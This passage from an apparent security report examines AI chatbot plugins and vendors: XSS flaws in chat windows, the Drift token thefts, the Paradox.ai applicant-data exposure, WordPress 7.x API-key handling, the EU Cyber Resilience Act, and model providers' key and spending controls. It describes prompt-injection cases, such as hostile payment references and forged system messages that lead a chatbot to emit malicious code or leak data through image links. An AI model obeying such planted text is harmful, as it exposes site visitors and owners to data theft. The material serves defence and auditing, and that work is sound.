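The attacker got in through the language model, but the flaw was in how Lenovo stored and displayed text. Chat products have had the same flaw with no model involved. In Tawk Live Chat, an attacker could upload a PDF containing code that ran when other people opened it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8349* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11952* (2025) describes a similar flaw in the transcripts that the Oct8ne chatbot sends by email. ChatterMate, a tool for building AI chatbots without programming, ran code that visitors typed into the chat,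 according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-24399* (2026).

### How a hostile answer reaches someone else

Lenovo's support agents opened customers' conversations as part of their job. Other researchers have found less obvious ways for a manipulated answer to reach a second person.

The security company Quarkslab audited a customer's live system and later reproduced the flaws in a fictional medical assistant to keep the customer's name private. The auditors started with an ordinary user's account and gained access to an administrator's, which gave them control of the whole platform. The chat window treated the model's answers as code, but that flaw alone affected only the auditors' own browser. The server also failed to check who owned a conversation, so any logged-in user could open one if they had its address. The developers had not set the standard protection that stops code in a page from reading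 a login token.

The missing ownership check is an ordinary web flaw that would have let users read each other's medical conversations even without a model. The model produced the code that turned this privacy problem into a takeover. Quarkslab advised its customer to fix the display of answers first, by treating every answer as untrusted. The reproduction used a customised model because the original was no longer available, so it doesn't show how readily today's models would write such an answer.

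The auditors also found that an answer could leak data without containing a program. To load a picture from another website, the browser must contact that website, and the picture's address can include information from the conversation. A chat window that removes programs but loads pictures from anywhere can therefore still leak data.

In the Quarkslab case, the victim had to open a link. In Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS*, an attacker could put hostile text in the reference line of a payment, and the customer would only have to ask the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions. This attack combines indirect prompt injection with unsafe display. The model matters more here because it copies a stranger's text from the bank's records into the chat window. Reviews at the bottle shop could be used in the same way if its plugin treated answers as code rather than plain text.

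Large model providers also make mistakes in how they display chats. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Parameter showed that a shared ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the account of anyone who opened the link, and that the code could read that person's private chats. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the flaw its highest severity rating and fixed it within eight days. Parameter tested the flaw only between separate accounts and reported no real attacks.

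ChatGPT's component for displaying mathematics was vulnerable because it accepted messages without checking who had sent them, and the model's behaviour hardly mattered. ChatGPT already ran code from conversations in a separate, isolated part of the page, and that isolation was not broken.

The case also shows the limits of a common second defence, a content security policy, which restricts where a page can load code from. Cybernews and Quarkslab both recommend one. ChatGPT had one, but it allowed scripts from YouTube, and the researchers used one of those scripts. Such a policy can limit the damage from a mistake in the chat window, but the window still has to display answers safely.

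### What a vendor holds

When a vendor supplies the chat window, a display flaw may affect all its customers. Cybernews researchers found a similar flaw to Lenovo's in the chatbot on the website of Yellow.ai, which sells chatbots. SC Media's *Yellow.ai chatbot vulnerability puts cookies at risk* lists Sony, Domino's and Hyundai among the chatbot's users, but they may not have been exposed. Yellow.ai stressed that its production environment has different security settings, according to CX Today's *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*. If so, the flaw was in the company's own website and not necessarily in the product it sells.

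An intruder can also take transcripts from every customer's site directly from the vendor, along with access tokens for any other systems that customers connected to the chatbot. The script that customers paste into their pages often runs with the same privileges as the site's own code, so someone who altered it at the vendor could alter thousands of websites. The two cases below each exposed a great deal of data, though neither involved a tampered script.

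### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift was a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let them connect it to Salesforce, the software many companies use to store customer records and support requests. Each connection used an OAuth token, which gave Drift access to the company's Salesforce account without a password.

In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many of these accounts. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from at least 8 August to 18 August. The thieves exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords and keys to further systems. Google was aware of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025), but the number that lost data could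 be lower.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, published an account of its breach. The thieves entered its Salesforce account on 12 August, studied it for several days and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste secrets into support requests, and when Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

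Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, which protected every customer's Salesforce account at once. But Cloudflare didn't learn that it was a victim until three days later, and it notified its own affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the main theft. Elastic, a search software company, said that it was never notified that it was affected, but that it investigated anyway and found that thieves could have reached one email account through another Drift connection.

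The early information was also incomplete. When Google published its report on 26 August, Salesloft was saying that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also used Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and told customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

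Months earlier, between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company stored its code, according to a company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the thefts did not result from a weakness in Drift. This may be narrowly true, because nobody has described an error in the chatbot's code. But the product's design put usable tokens for hundreds of companies in one place, where one intruder could collect them.

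The language model played no part in the thefts. A chat product staffed entirely by people would have lost the same tokens if it had the same connections. The amount of access each customer had granted did affect the risk. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, which it said greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Secureworks, which belongs to Sophos, had shut down its Drift account and all the connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

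Drift's remaining customers may soon have reason to follow Secureworks. In March 2026 the merged company Clari + Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire Drift and refer customers to 1mind, according to 1mind (2026). Salesloft presented this as a move to more advanced technology and didn't mention the thefts. If a customer removes the chat window but not the old connection, a vendor it no longer uses may still have a working token.

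### 64 million records behind a six-digit password

Olivia is a chatbot that interviews job applicants for McDonald's. It belongs to Paradox.ai, a vendor of hiring chatbots. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the site it runs on. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site in mid-2025 and described the results in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* They first tried prompt injection, which failed because Olivia seemed to choose from a list of prepared replies.

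Then they found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and got in with "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant with no real applicants. But the server had a missing authorization flaw, a type common in the plugin databases. Anyone with an account could get any applicant's record by supplying its number, because the server didn't check which restaurant the account belonged to. The records contained names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses, and tokens for logging in as the applicant.

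Carroll and Curry wrote that the flaws exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. They seem to have taken the figure from the record numbers, since their own test application was numbered about 64,185,742. Paradox.ai objected in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the records were chat interactions, not job applications, and that most contained no personal information. That could be true, and some people will also have applied more than once. But if just under half of the records contained personal details, that would still be about 30 million records.

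Both sides agree that the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details. Paradox.ai said that nobody else had used the test account, which had been idle since 2019, and that no data had leaked publicly. It disabled the password within two hours of the report and fixed both flaws by the next evening. McDonald's said it had told the vendor to fix the problem immediately, according to Communications of the ACM.

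McDonald's franchisees could not have prevented this, because the vendor had created the account and written the server's code. The vendor had not found either problem in its own security tests. A plain web form using the same server would have exposed the same data, so the flaws did not depend on a language model.

Paradox.ai said that the incident affected only one client, but the journalist Brian Krebs reported a related problem that involved several others (Krebs on Security, 2025). In June 2025, he wrote, malicious software stole hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device. They included a seven-digit password that the developer had at one point used for the accounts of other large clients, among them Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger form of login since 2020. However, the stolen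 data also included the developer's password for that stronger login and a cookie that would not expire for months. There is no report that anyone used the password or cookie to reach applicants' data.

The company passed two recognised security audits in 2019, the last year anyone had logged in to the test account, but the audits did not uncover a six-digit password. The company told Krebs that its contractors did not have to meet the same standards at the time. A shop choosing a chat vendor often has little to go on except such certificates.

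### Vendor breaches in 2026

Several companies that handle conversations for others had security failures in late 2026. Of these, Genesys, which sells software for customer service centres, is the closest to a website chat vendor. *Genesys Hack Exposes Customer Data From Internal Systems* (Arghire, 2026) reports that thieves took data from the company's customer records and training systems, but that the platforms its customers use were not affected. The thieves did not need a chatbot, because the data came from ordinary business systems.

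The same month, researchers found that 302.ai, which resells access to AI models, had left 17.6 million files in online storage that outsiders could open. These included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that criminals found the files. The storage mistake could have exposed any kind of document.

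In November, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, disclosed its second security incident. The incident exposed some people's conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking program (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*). The conversations leaked from a supplier's systems, so a safer chat window at Notion would not have protected them.

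Suppliers like these complicate the choice between the two designs. A site-run plugin avoids a chat vendor but still relies on the companies behind the model. An owner who buys model access from a cheap reseller may be adding the kind of vendor the design was supposed to avoid.

### Many small risks or one large one

The designs differ most clearly in how repairs reach websites. Version 8.5.0 of the site-run plugin WPBot fixes one of the XSS flaws in how it handles conversations, according to Wordfence's *WPBot <= 8.4.9*, but each of the thousands of site owners who use the plugin has to install that version or have automatic updates switched on.

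ServiceNow, which sells workplace software with AI assistants, allows a comparison between copies hosted by the vendor and copies run by customers, because it offers the same product both ways. In October 2025 a researcher told the company about a flaw that let outsiders impersonate a user and do whatever that user could do. On 30 October ServiceNow updated most of the copies it hosts, so those customers didn't have to do anything, and gave patches to customers who run their own copies to install themselves, according to The Hacker News (2026). There was no evidence of an attack on either group. The flaw was a failure to establish who was making a request, which can happen in software without a language model.

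However, a break-in at a vendor can expose all its customers at once. If 1,000 shops run their own plugins and each has a 5% chance of a break-in during a year, about 50 of them will suffer one, probably at different times. If the same shops all used one vendor with a 1% chance of a break-in, the average would be only ten shops a year, but in a bad year all 1,000 would be exposed. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. With numbers like these, a shop owner would sensibly choose the vendor, though a regulator worried about the worst year might not.

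The contrast is less sharp in practice. Failures of site-run plugins are correlated, because thousands of sites run the same code and attackers can automatically try a newly published flaw on all of them. A vendor's risk probably grows with its number of customers, because an intruder gains more from breaking in. Drift's systems held data for hundreds of companies, which gave a thief reason to spend months on them that a single company's chat window would not have.

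A serious flaw in a site-run plugin can give an intruder control of the whole site, as several flaws in AI Engine could. The vendor breaches described here exposed conversations, contact details and connected accounts, but none is known to have given anyone control of a customer's website.

For a small shop where nobody installs updates, a hosted service is therefore probably the safer choice, if the owner connects it to as few other systems as possible. An organisation with its own security staff and confidential conversations has more reason to run a plugin on its own site, because it can install patches within hours and decide for itself how long to keep transcripts. The customers who lost the most in the Drift thefts had connected a chat window to their support records, so an owner considering such a connection can first check what a thief could learn from those records.

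## What should plugin authors guarantee?

A vendor's certificates and a count of known flaws don't show an owner how a chatbot handles messages, so plugin authors could help by making a few specific promises that someone else can check. Most of the failures described so far came from code that the plugin's author or the vendor controlled, and it is reasonable to ask for firm promises about that code. Plugin authors can't honestly promise that nobody will ever trick the model, because that depends partly on the model provider.

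### Eight guarantees that outsiders can check

| Guarantee | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| The API key stays on the server. | Set up a test site with a spare key and look for that key, plain or encoded, in everything the site sends to a visitor's browser. |
| Every endpoint checks permission. | List the endpoints from the plugin's code and confirm that each one checks what the caller may do, not just whether the caller has logged in. For a hosted service, confirm with two test accounts that neither can open the other's chats. |
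| The server stores or signs the conversation history. | Change an earlier message in a test conversation. The server should reject or ignore the change. |
| Strangers' text is left out or marked, and never has the system role. | Post a harmless invented fact as a comment on a test page and ask the chatbot about it. If the chatbot knows the fact, look up the comment's role in the model provider's log. |
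| Tools have only the power they need. | Read each tool's permissions and confirm that code, not the prompt, fixes the values a visitor shouldn't choose. |
| Risky options are off, with a clear explanation beside them. | Install the plugin afresh and see what is on. Then see what the official setup guide tells owners to switch on. |
| The chat window displays answers as text. | Ask for an answer that contains harmless page code. It should appear as characters, both in the chat window and on the screen where staff read old chats. |
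| Logs show the owner what the model received. | Compare the plugin's log of a test conversation with the model provider's log. |

These checks belong on a test site, or on a vendor's service with the vendor's permission. They are easiest for site-run plugins, because anyone can read the code. With a hosted service, an outsider can use a browser to check the key, the history and the display of answers, but not the message roles or the vendor's internal endpoints. A vendor could have an auditor check those and publish the result, or show customers the full list of messages sent to the model for each question.

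The results in Kaya and colleagues can be used to roughly assess plugins on three of the eight guarantees. Before the researchers contacted anyone, nine of the 17 plugins kept visitors from falsifying the conversation history. Of the 15 that collected website text, eight kept it out of the system role, and two showed it in their own logs. But neither of those two checked the history, so no plugin that collected website text met all three guarantees. One plugin protected the history and put retrieved text in the tool role, where it belongs, but it sent the owner's system prompt to every visitor. Each of the three guarantees is feasible individually, since at least two plugins met each one.

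### How developers responded in 2024

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told eight plugin developers about the history flaw, and four replied within three days. Those four developers' plugins accounted for about 89% of the roughly 13,300 sites that used the eight plugins in April 2025, so the silence of the others matters less than if all eight plugins were equally popular.

All three developers of site-run plugins in the group replied, but none fully fixed the flaw. Only one of the five hosted vendors replied in those three days. It was the largest, and by December it had made a fix that covered about 57% of the affected sites.

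The developer of the most popular site-run plugin objected that some workflows modify messages. This developer only added a warning to the log, which helps only owners who read their logs. Another developer quickly stopped sending system prompts to visitors' browsers but left the conversation history unchecked, perhaps because removing a prompt from a web page was much less work than changing how the plugin stores conversations. A third developer only partly closed the leak of API keys.

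Neither of the two developers who heard about indirect injection had acted by the time the paper appeared. There seems to be no public record that the history flaw was later fully fixed in the other seven plugins. The paper identifies the plugins only by number, which makes sense while sites are still exposed, but it means that owners can't look up their own plugin and a developer who fixes the flaw gets no public credit.

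### The case for asking less

Many plugin authors work alone or in small teams, and some give their plugins away. Those who do may feel that people who pay nothing can't demand much. Kaya and colleagues don't expect plugin developers to adopt the stronger defences from the research literature, because these take engineering work and add API costs. Strict demands might also make the conscientious authors quit first.

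These are good arguments against requiring, for example, a second model to inspect every message. They are weaker against the eight guarantees, and a small team can satisfy several of them by leaving out features it can't secure.

Four of the guarantees add almost nothing to the cost of running a plugin. Keeping the key out of the visitor's browser requires passing messages through a server, which every WordPress site already has. Permission checks take a few lines of code per endpoint and use no paid model time. Plugin authors may lose some customers by leaving risky options off by default, since each extra setup step makes people more likely to give up. AI Engine's No-Auth URL existed to save site owners a step, but owners can still choose such a shortcut after reading what it does.

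A plugin that displays answers as text can still show the product pictures and "buy" buttons that shops want. The model can supply a product number, and the plugin can build the picture and the button from the shop's own database.

Storing the history costs money and brings privacy duties, but an author who wants to avoid both can sign the messages instead. The objection about workflows applies only to those in which the browser rewrites the chatbot's past answers or adds system messages, and their developers would have to move that code to the server. Other workflows would still work. Suppose the bottle shop's page adds the name of the bottle on screen to each question before sending it. The server can't distinguish the addition from something the visitor wrote, because it is made in the visitor's browser, but the plugin can still accept it as part of the user's message, with no more authority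 than a visitor has.

Full logs also create a privacy risk, because they contain whatever customers typed. A plugin can delete them after a few weeks and restrict who may read them. Vendors may not want to reveal their standing instructions, but they could hide those and still show the retrieved passages with the role of each. That would be enough for an owner to find the review that led to a strange answer.

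The guarantees about strangers' text and tools conflict most with what customers want. A shop may want its chatbot to answer from reviews, and the guarantee allows that if the plugin marks the reviews and gives them a low-ranking role. Moving a passage from the system role to the tool role adds no text to pay for. It could make the model use the passage less, but Kaya and colleagues measured only attacks, not the quality of ordinary answers. A plugin author worried about this would have to test the move before making it for every customer.

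Limiting what a tool can do takes more work than any other guarantee, because each tool needs its own rules. For instance, an order lookup has to be tied to the customer's login. An author who has no time for that can have the chatbot link to the shop's account page, which already checks the customer's identity. This is less convenient for customers than an order lookup, but a free plugin doesn't have to include one.

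### What WordPress can take over

If thousands of small developers each have to solve the same problems, many will make mistakes, so it helps when the CMS solves them once. WordPress.org, which runs the main plugin directory, reviews new plugins before listing them. Under its guidelines, developers are responsible for what their plugins do and must document outside services and get users' consent before collecting data. The guidelines don't seem to cover message roles or conversation histories. Developers normally publish later versions without another full review, and AI Engine's No-Auth URL flaw was introduced in an update. If a plugin's author doesn't fix a flaw, WordPress.org can close the plugin's page, which stops new installations but leaves existing copies running.

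In WordPress 7.0, an administrator can enter an API key for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI once, instead of separately in each chatbot plugin. Make WordPress' developer guide *Introducing the AI Client in WordPress 7.0* (2026) explains that plugins send their prompts through a shared AI Client and do not have to handle the key. A plugin that uses this client has no reason to save its own copies of the key, as AIWU did with every task.

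The same guide addresses the risk of strangers running prompts at the owner's expense. A separate package lets code in the browser send any prompt to the model. By default only administrators can use it, and the guide advises against using it in plugins meant for general release. It recommends giving each AI feature its own endpoint and permission check, and keeping the prompt on the server. Plugins can also block particular prompts before WordPress sends them, such as all those from people who aren't administrators.

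**How WordPress stores the keys.** According to Make WordPress' *Introducing the Connectors API in WordPress 7.0* (2026), WordPress looks for a key first in the server's environment settings, then in the site's own code, and last in the database. The first two take some technical skill, so owners who don't program will mostly end up storing keys in the database. Those keys are masked on screen but not encrypted, which means someone who steals a copy of the database can read them.

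WordPress's developers discussed encrypting stored API keys in gziolo's *Security audit for API key storage on the Connectors screen*, a ticket that is still open. The obvious place for the encryption secret is the site's configuration file, but some sites regularly change the secrets in that file, and owners who move a site may not carry them over. WordPress could then no longer decrypt the API key. The developers decided they couldn't solve this in time for version 7.0. One of them, flixos90, added that encryption wouldn't help against a malicious plugin already running on the site. They did fix a smaller problem, a little-known settings screen that showed the keys in full. It now shows only the last four characters, according to Make WordPress Core.

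Another contributor to the ticket, dpknauss, tested a late pre-release version and was more worried about people replacing keys than reading them. Anyone with general permission to manage WordPress settings could swap the company's key for one from their own account, possibly read the prompts that passed through it, and later restore the old key, all without WordPress notifying anyone. WordPress already has safeguards for some other sensitive changes, such as a new administrator email address, and dpknauss proposed similar notices for keys, along with a narrower permission. This would also help against outsiders, since one of the flaws in the AYS plugin let them change the key.

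WordPress may soon offer plugins a better way to store API keys. Make WordPress Core's *Proposal* (2026) says that every plugin that needs an API key now writes it to the database in plain text, and proposes a Secrets API for version 7.2 to address this. The API would encrypt secrets with a key kept outside the database, and would let hosting companies store the secrets elsewhere. Make WordPress Hosting's *Call to test* (2026) asked hosting companies to try it by 17 November, but Dubey's *WordPress 7.2 Secrets API vs App Passwords and OAuth* (2026) reports that on 15 November developers were still arguing in public over whether it belonged in 7.2. That version is due on 8 December 2026, and Dubey's *WordPress 7.2* (2026) notes that some planned changes have been pulled from it. Even if the Secrets API is included in 7.2, WordPress will still have to move existing AI keys into it. Until then,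 Dubey recommends that owners put the key in the server's environment settings if they can.

Once an administrator has entered an API key, every plugin on the site can use it through the shared library, according to webhosting.today (2026). This leaves fewer copies of the key to protect, but it also lets a mistake in one plugin do more damage. If a forgotten quiz plugin lets strangers send prompts, their usage is charged to the same account that pays for the shop's chatbot and may use up its quota.

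The WordPress project's own AI plugin, which site owners install separately, has an option called Connector Approvals that requires an administrator to approve each plugin before it can use the AI connections, and another that logs AI requests, according to WordPress. Approval should keep honest plugins from using the connections without the administrator's knowledge, but a malicious plugin could probably bypass it and read the API key from the database, since plugins run with much the same access as WordPress itself. Developers have also discussed a separate permission for sending prompts and a single switch that turns off WordPress's AI functions for the whole site, according to Make WordPress Core.

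Since WordPress 6.9, released in late 2025, plugins have been able to register their functions as "abilities", each with a description of its input and output and a rule about who may use it. The official MCP Adapter turns these abilities into tools for AI systems (WordPress, 2026). This could prevent many of the MCP flaws described earlier, because plugin authors no longer have to write the connection and the sign-in checks from scratch. But the adapter relies on each ability's access rule, so it doesn't help if the plugin's author writes a careless one.

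Version 7.1 added a single setting that marks an ability as public, according to Make WordPress' *WordPress 7.1 Field Guide* (2026). The October release of the project's AI plugin goes further, with an experimental screen where the owner can see every ability and choose which ones AI agents can reach, according to Make WordPress' *What’s new in AI 1.5.0 (29 OCTOBER 2026)?* (2026). It also shows owners, before they switch on a feature, when the feature runs, what it sends to the model provider and how many requests it makes. This comes close to meeting the guarantee about risky options.

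Even the project's own plugin has had trouble with the other guarantees. The October release fixed two reported security flaws. It also extended an experimental feature that offers posts to AI agents as plain text, and each post now includes its approved comments. The comments may be useful context, but strangers write them, and approval protects the site only if moderators can recognise instructions aimed at a machine.

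WordPress leaves several of the guarantees to the plugin's author. The AI Client has a function for adding conversation history, but the plugin supplies that history, so a plugin that accepts a falsified history will presumably pass it on. The author also decides where retrieved text goes. For displaying answers, WordPress's guide sets a good example by running the model's text through a filter that removes scripts. But the filter still allows the formatting of an ordinary blog post, including images from other websites, which can leak data from a chat.

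None of this helps a plugin unless its author adopts it. Authors who still support WordPress versions older than 7.0 have to keep their own key-handling code or bundle WordPress's library, and many older chatbot plugins will probably remain unchanged for years.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU has made some of these guarantees legal duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software that a business supplies in the EU, wherever the business is based. Under the adopted text, the duty to report exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

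A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Both go through a shared platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The manufacturer also has to inform affected users, which may be hard for a free plugin's author who doesn't know who installed it. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second. These duties apply to products already on the market.

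The reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw in someone's system without permission. The 2024 reports about unchecked histories would not have triggered it, because nobody had shown that attackers were using the flaw. Blocked attempts like those recorded against AI Engine probably wouldn't trigger it either.

The legal duty to have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports begins in December 2027, so Patchstack seems to have been a year early when it wrote that every commercial WordPress plugin would need a vulnerability disclosure programme by law in 2026. In practice, though, a developer who doesn't read security reports will struggle to meet a 24-hour deadline. Patchstack offers plugin authors a free programme in which its staff check incoming reports. It has a commercial interest in this, but the service partly answers the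 complaint that small teams can't cope.

Free and open-source software is outside the Act unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a chatbot plugin and earns nothing from it has no duties. Every plugin in the WordPress.org directory has an open-source licence, but that alone doesn't exempt it. Many chatbot plugins have a free version that leads customers to a paid one. Their authors are probably covered, since the Act's introductory text treats a product as commercial when its maker intends to earn money from it in ways other than charging for it. "Stewards", organisations that support open-source software for commercial use without selling it themselves, have lighter duties and don't face fines.

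The duties that begin in December 2027 resemble several of the eight guarantees. Products will have to have secure default settings, protect against unauthorised access, and be no more exposed to attack than necessary. Manufacturers will have to protect data against unauthorised changes, and a plugin that lets any visitor rewrite the conversation history would seem to violate that duty. They will also have to provide records of security-relevant activity and free security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act doesn't mention message roles or retrieved text, so regulators and standards bodies will have to work out how its general wording applies to chatbots.

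Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The design rules don't apply to products that went on sale before December 2027 unless their makers substantially change them later, so an old plugin that gets only small updates may never have to meet those rules.

The Act applies less clearly to hosted chat services. It covers a vendor's servers when a product depends on them to work, as a WordPress plugin that connects to the vendor's chatbot would. A service that customers add by pasting in a script may not count as a product, and other EU rules for online services would then matter more. Developers of small plugins that run on the site itself would then have stricter duties under the Act than some vendors whose chatbots run on far more websites.

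## What should model providers guarantee?

A plugin's author controls the code around the model, but the model provider issues the API key, charges for its use and trains the model. Some of what a site owner needs from the provider is ordinary software, such as a spending limit on each key. The provider can guarantee that limit because its own servers count the spending and can refuse further requests. It can also make a model less likely to obey planted instructions, but it can't guarantee that the model never will, because nobody yet knows how to train a model to ignore them reliably.

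### Limits on what a key can do

A key for the bottle shop's chatbot should be able to run that chatbot and nothing else. Google comes closest to this by default, since keys made in its AI Studio work only for Gemini. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes keys that work in a single workspace, a compartment of the customer's account with its own files and limits. OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* says a new key has full permissions unless the customer restricts it to particular functions. OpenAI's *Admin APIs* explains that customers can also limit a project to certain models, so a thief couldn't use the shop's key to run the most expensive one.

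All three companies let customers restrict the internet addresses from which they accept requests. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* says that requests from any other address then fail, even with a valid key. This restriction would have made the keys that leaked from the AYS plugin almost useless to a thief. It is harder to use on cheap hosting, where many websites may share an address and the host may change it. It also would not stop subscribers from running up charges through the WPBot flaw, because those requests came from the site's own server.

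OpenAI and Anthropic also offer keys that expire. This helps when nobody maintains a chatbot, because a stolen key stops working on a known date. But the chatbot stops working then too, so many owners will probably choose a key that never expires.

### Caps that stop spending

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which leaves the API running, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. The customer has to switch the hard limit on.

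Each company also sets a monthly spending ceiling that rises with the customer's tier. For the lowest paid tier, Google's *Billing* puts it at $250 and Anthropic's *Rate limits* puts it at $500. A $250 ceiling would have prevented the $82,000 bill from the stolen Gemini key. But Google moves customers up automatically as they pay, and it counts what they spend on its other cloud services, so a company could have a ceiling of $20,000 or more before it first uses Gemini. Anthropic's ceilings jump from $1,000 in the second tier to $200,000 in the third.

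Owners can set lower limits themselves. Anthropic lets them do this for the whole account or for any single workspace except the default one, according to its *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console*.

Google's project caps take effect about ten minutes late, and according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, customers are responsible for whatever they spend in the meantime. At the rate of the $82,000 bill, ten minutes would cost about $285, which most shops could afford.

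A cap also lets an attacker switch the chatbot off. When a prepaid Google balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops working at once, so a thief who has only the chatbot's key could shut down the owner's other Gemini software. A separate, lower cap on the chatbot's project would largely prevent this.

A provider that offers a spending cap should also promise not to turn it into an alert without asking the owner. In May 2024 the programmer Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI project limit that rejected further requests, because it protected public demonstrations from runaway bills. A later post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI's description of a project budget that only sent alerts. Hard limits have since returned, but an owner who set one in 2024 and forgot about it may have been unprotected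 for part of that time.

### Finding leaked keys

In 2021, GitHub, where many programmers publish their code, began scanning every public change for OpenAI keys and sending any it found to OpenAI to disable, a process that takes seconds (GitHub, 2021). Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* describes a similar arrangement for Claude keys. OpenAI also promises to disable any key it detects elsewhere on the public internet or in an app from an app store.

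These promises cover only keys that somebody finds. Several of the leaky chatbot plugins returned the key only when someone called a particular endpoint, so a scanner that reads web pages would probably have missed it. A thief also has no reason to publish a stolen key. A scanner would have a better chance of finding keys from the plugin that sent OpenAI keys to every visitor's browser, though there is no report of whether OpenAI found those.

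Model providers could, with little effort, guarantee outsiders an easy way to report exposed API keys. The security researcher Silas Cutler runs KeyDrop, a project that scans the internet for keys and tries to report them to the companies that issued them. According to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*, the project would work better if more companies made reporting easy.

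Providers could also promise to warn customers before an existing key gains new capabilities, which Google failed to do when its map keys began to work for Gemini. None of the three companies makes this promise in its guides to API keys. Leon expects the same problem at other companies that add AI to older platforms. A stronger guarantee would keep a key from accessing any new service until its owner allows it. Google's rejection of unrestricted keys has roughly that effect for Gemini.

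### Credentials that are safe in a browser

All three companies tell developers to keep ordinary keys on a server. Anthropic accepts calls from a browser only if the developer turns on an option with "dangerous" in its name, and some business customers can't turn it on.

A short-lived token is a safer substitute for the real key in a visitor's browser. The shop's server uses the real key to request a token and passes the token to the browser. Google's *Ephemeral tokens* describes tokens that, by default, allow one minute to start a session and 30 minutes to use it. They work only with the Live API, Google's service for real-time conversation. OpenAI has similar tokens for its real-time service. Anthropic has them for iPhone and Mac apps but not for websites.

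The difference between Google's and OpenAI's tokens matters for falsified conversations. A developer can lock Google's token to chosen settings and keep the system prompt on the server. OpenAI also lets developers attach settings to its token, but the browser can override them. If a plugin's author put the shop's rules in those settings, a visitor could presumably replace them.

The hosted version of OpenAI's *ChatKit*, a ready-made chat window, came close to a safe chatbot for people who don't want to build one. OpenAI ran the workflow behind the chat, and the visitor's browser received only a temporary secret. This design gives plugin developers much less opportunity to mishandle the key or the message roles. But OpenAI closed the hosted version to new projects, scheduled its shutdown for 30 November 2026 and told customers to run the server part themselves, which returns the risky work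 to the people who have most often got it wrong.

### Rules about message roles

Plugin authors can label messages correctly only if the provider explains its labels, which differ between companies. According to the *system prompt* entry in Real Python's programming reference, the owner's instructions go in a "developer" message at OpenAI, while Anthropic and Google have separate fields for them. A plugin that supports all three has to translate between formats whose rules change.

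A recent change to Claude removes an accidental safeguard against forged system messages. Claude models used to accept only one system message, so a plugin that forwarded a forged one usually got an error. Developers can now add system messages partway through a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*. Amazon Web Services' page of the same name says Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family support this. The feature lets developers add a rule without changing the start of the prompt, which would slow down later requests or raise their cost. But a careless plugin might now deliver a visitor's forged message with the shop's authority. This risk follows from the documentation, and there is no recorded attack of this kind.

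Anthropic gives developers fairly clear guidance on handling text from outside sources. They should put it in tool results, which Claude treats as untrusted data, and wrap it in JSON, a structured format that stops the text from closing its own container and being read as an instruction. A plugin author can follow both rules without knowing much about how models work.

The table compares what the three companies document.

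| Guarantee | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key limited to one service | optional limits; full permissions by default | optional limit to one workspace | default for keys made in AI Studio |
| Spending cap that stops use | ceiling by tier; optional hard limit | ceiling by tier; optional lower limit | ceiling by tier; optional project cap, about ten minutes late |
| Fast blocking of leaked keys | any key it detects in public | keys that GitHub finds in public code | auth keys that it detects as leaked |
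| Notice before a key gains powers | none in its key guides | none in its key guides | none in its key guides |
| Short-lived browser credentials | real-time service and ChatKit | none for websites | ephemeral tokens, for the Live API only |
| Rules on message roles | published ranking; tool output has no authority by default | separate system prompt; tool results count as untrusted | separate field for the owner's instructions |

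For apps on a visitor's device, Google also has the Firebase route described earlier.

### How often models still obey

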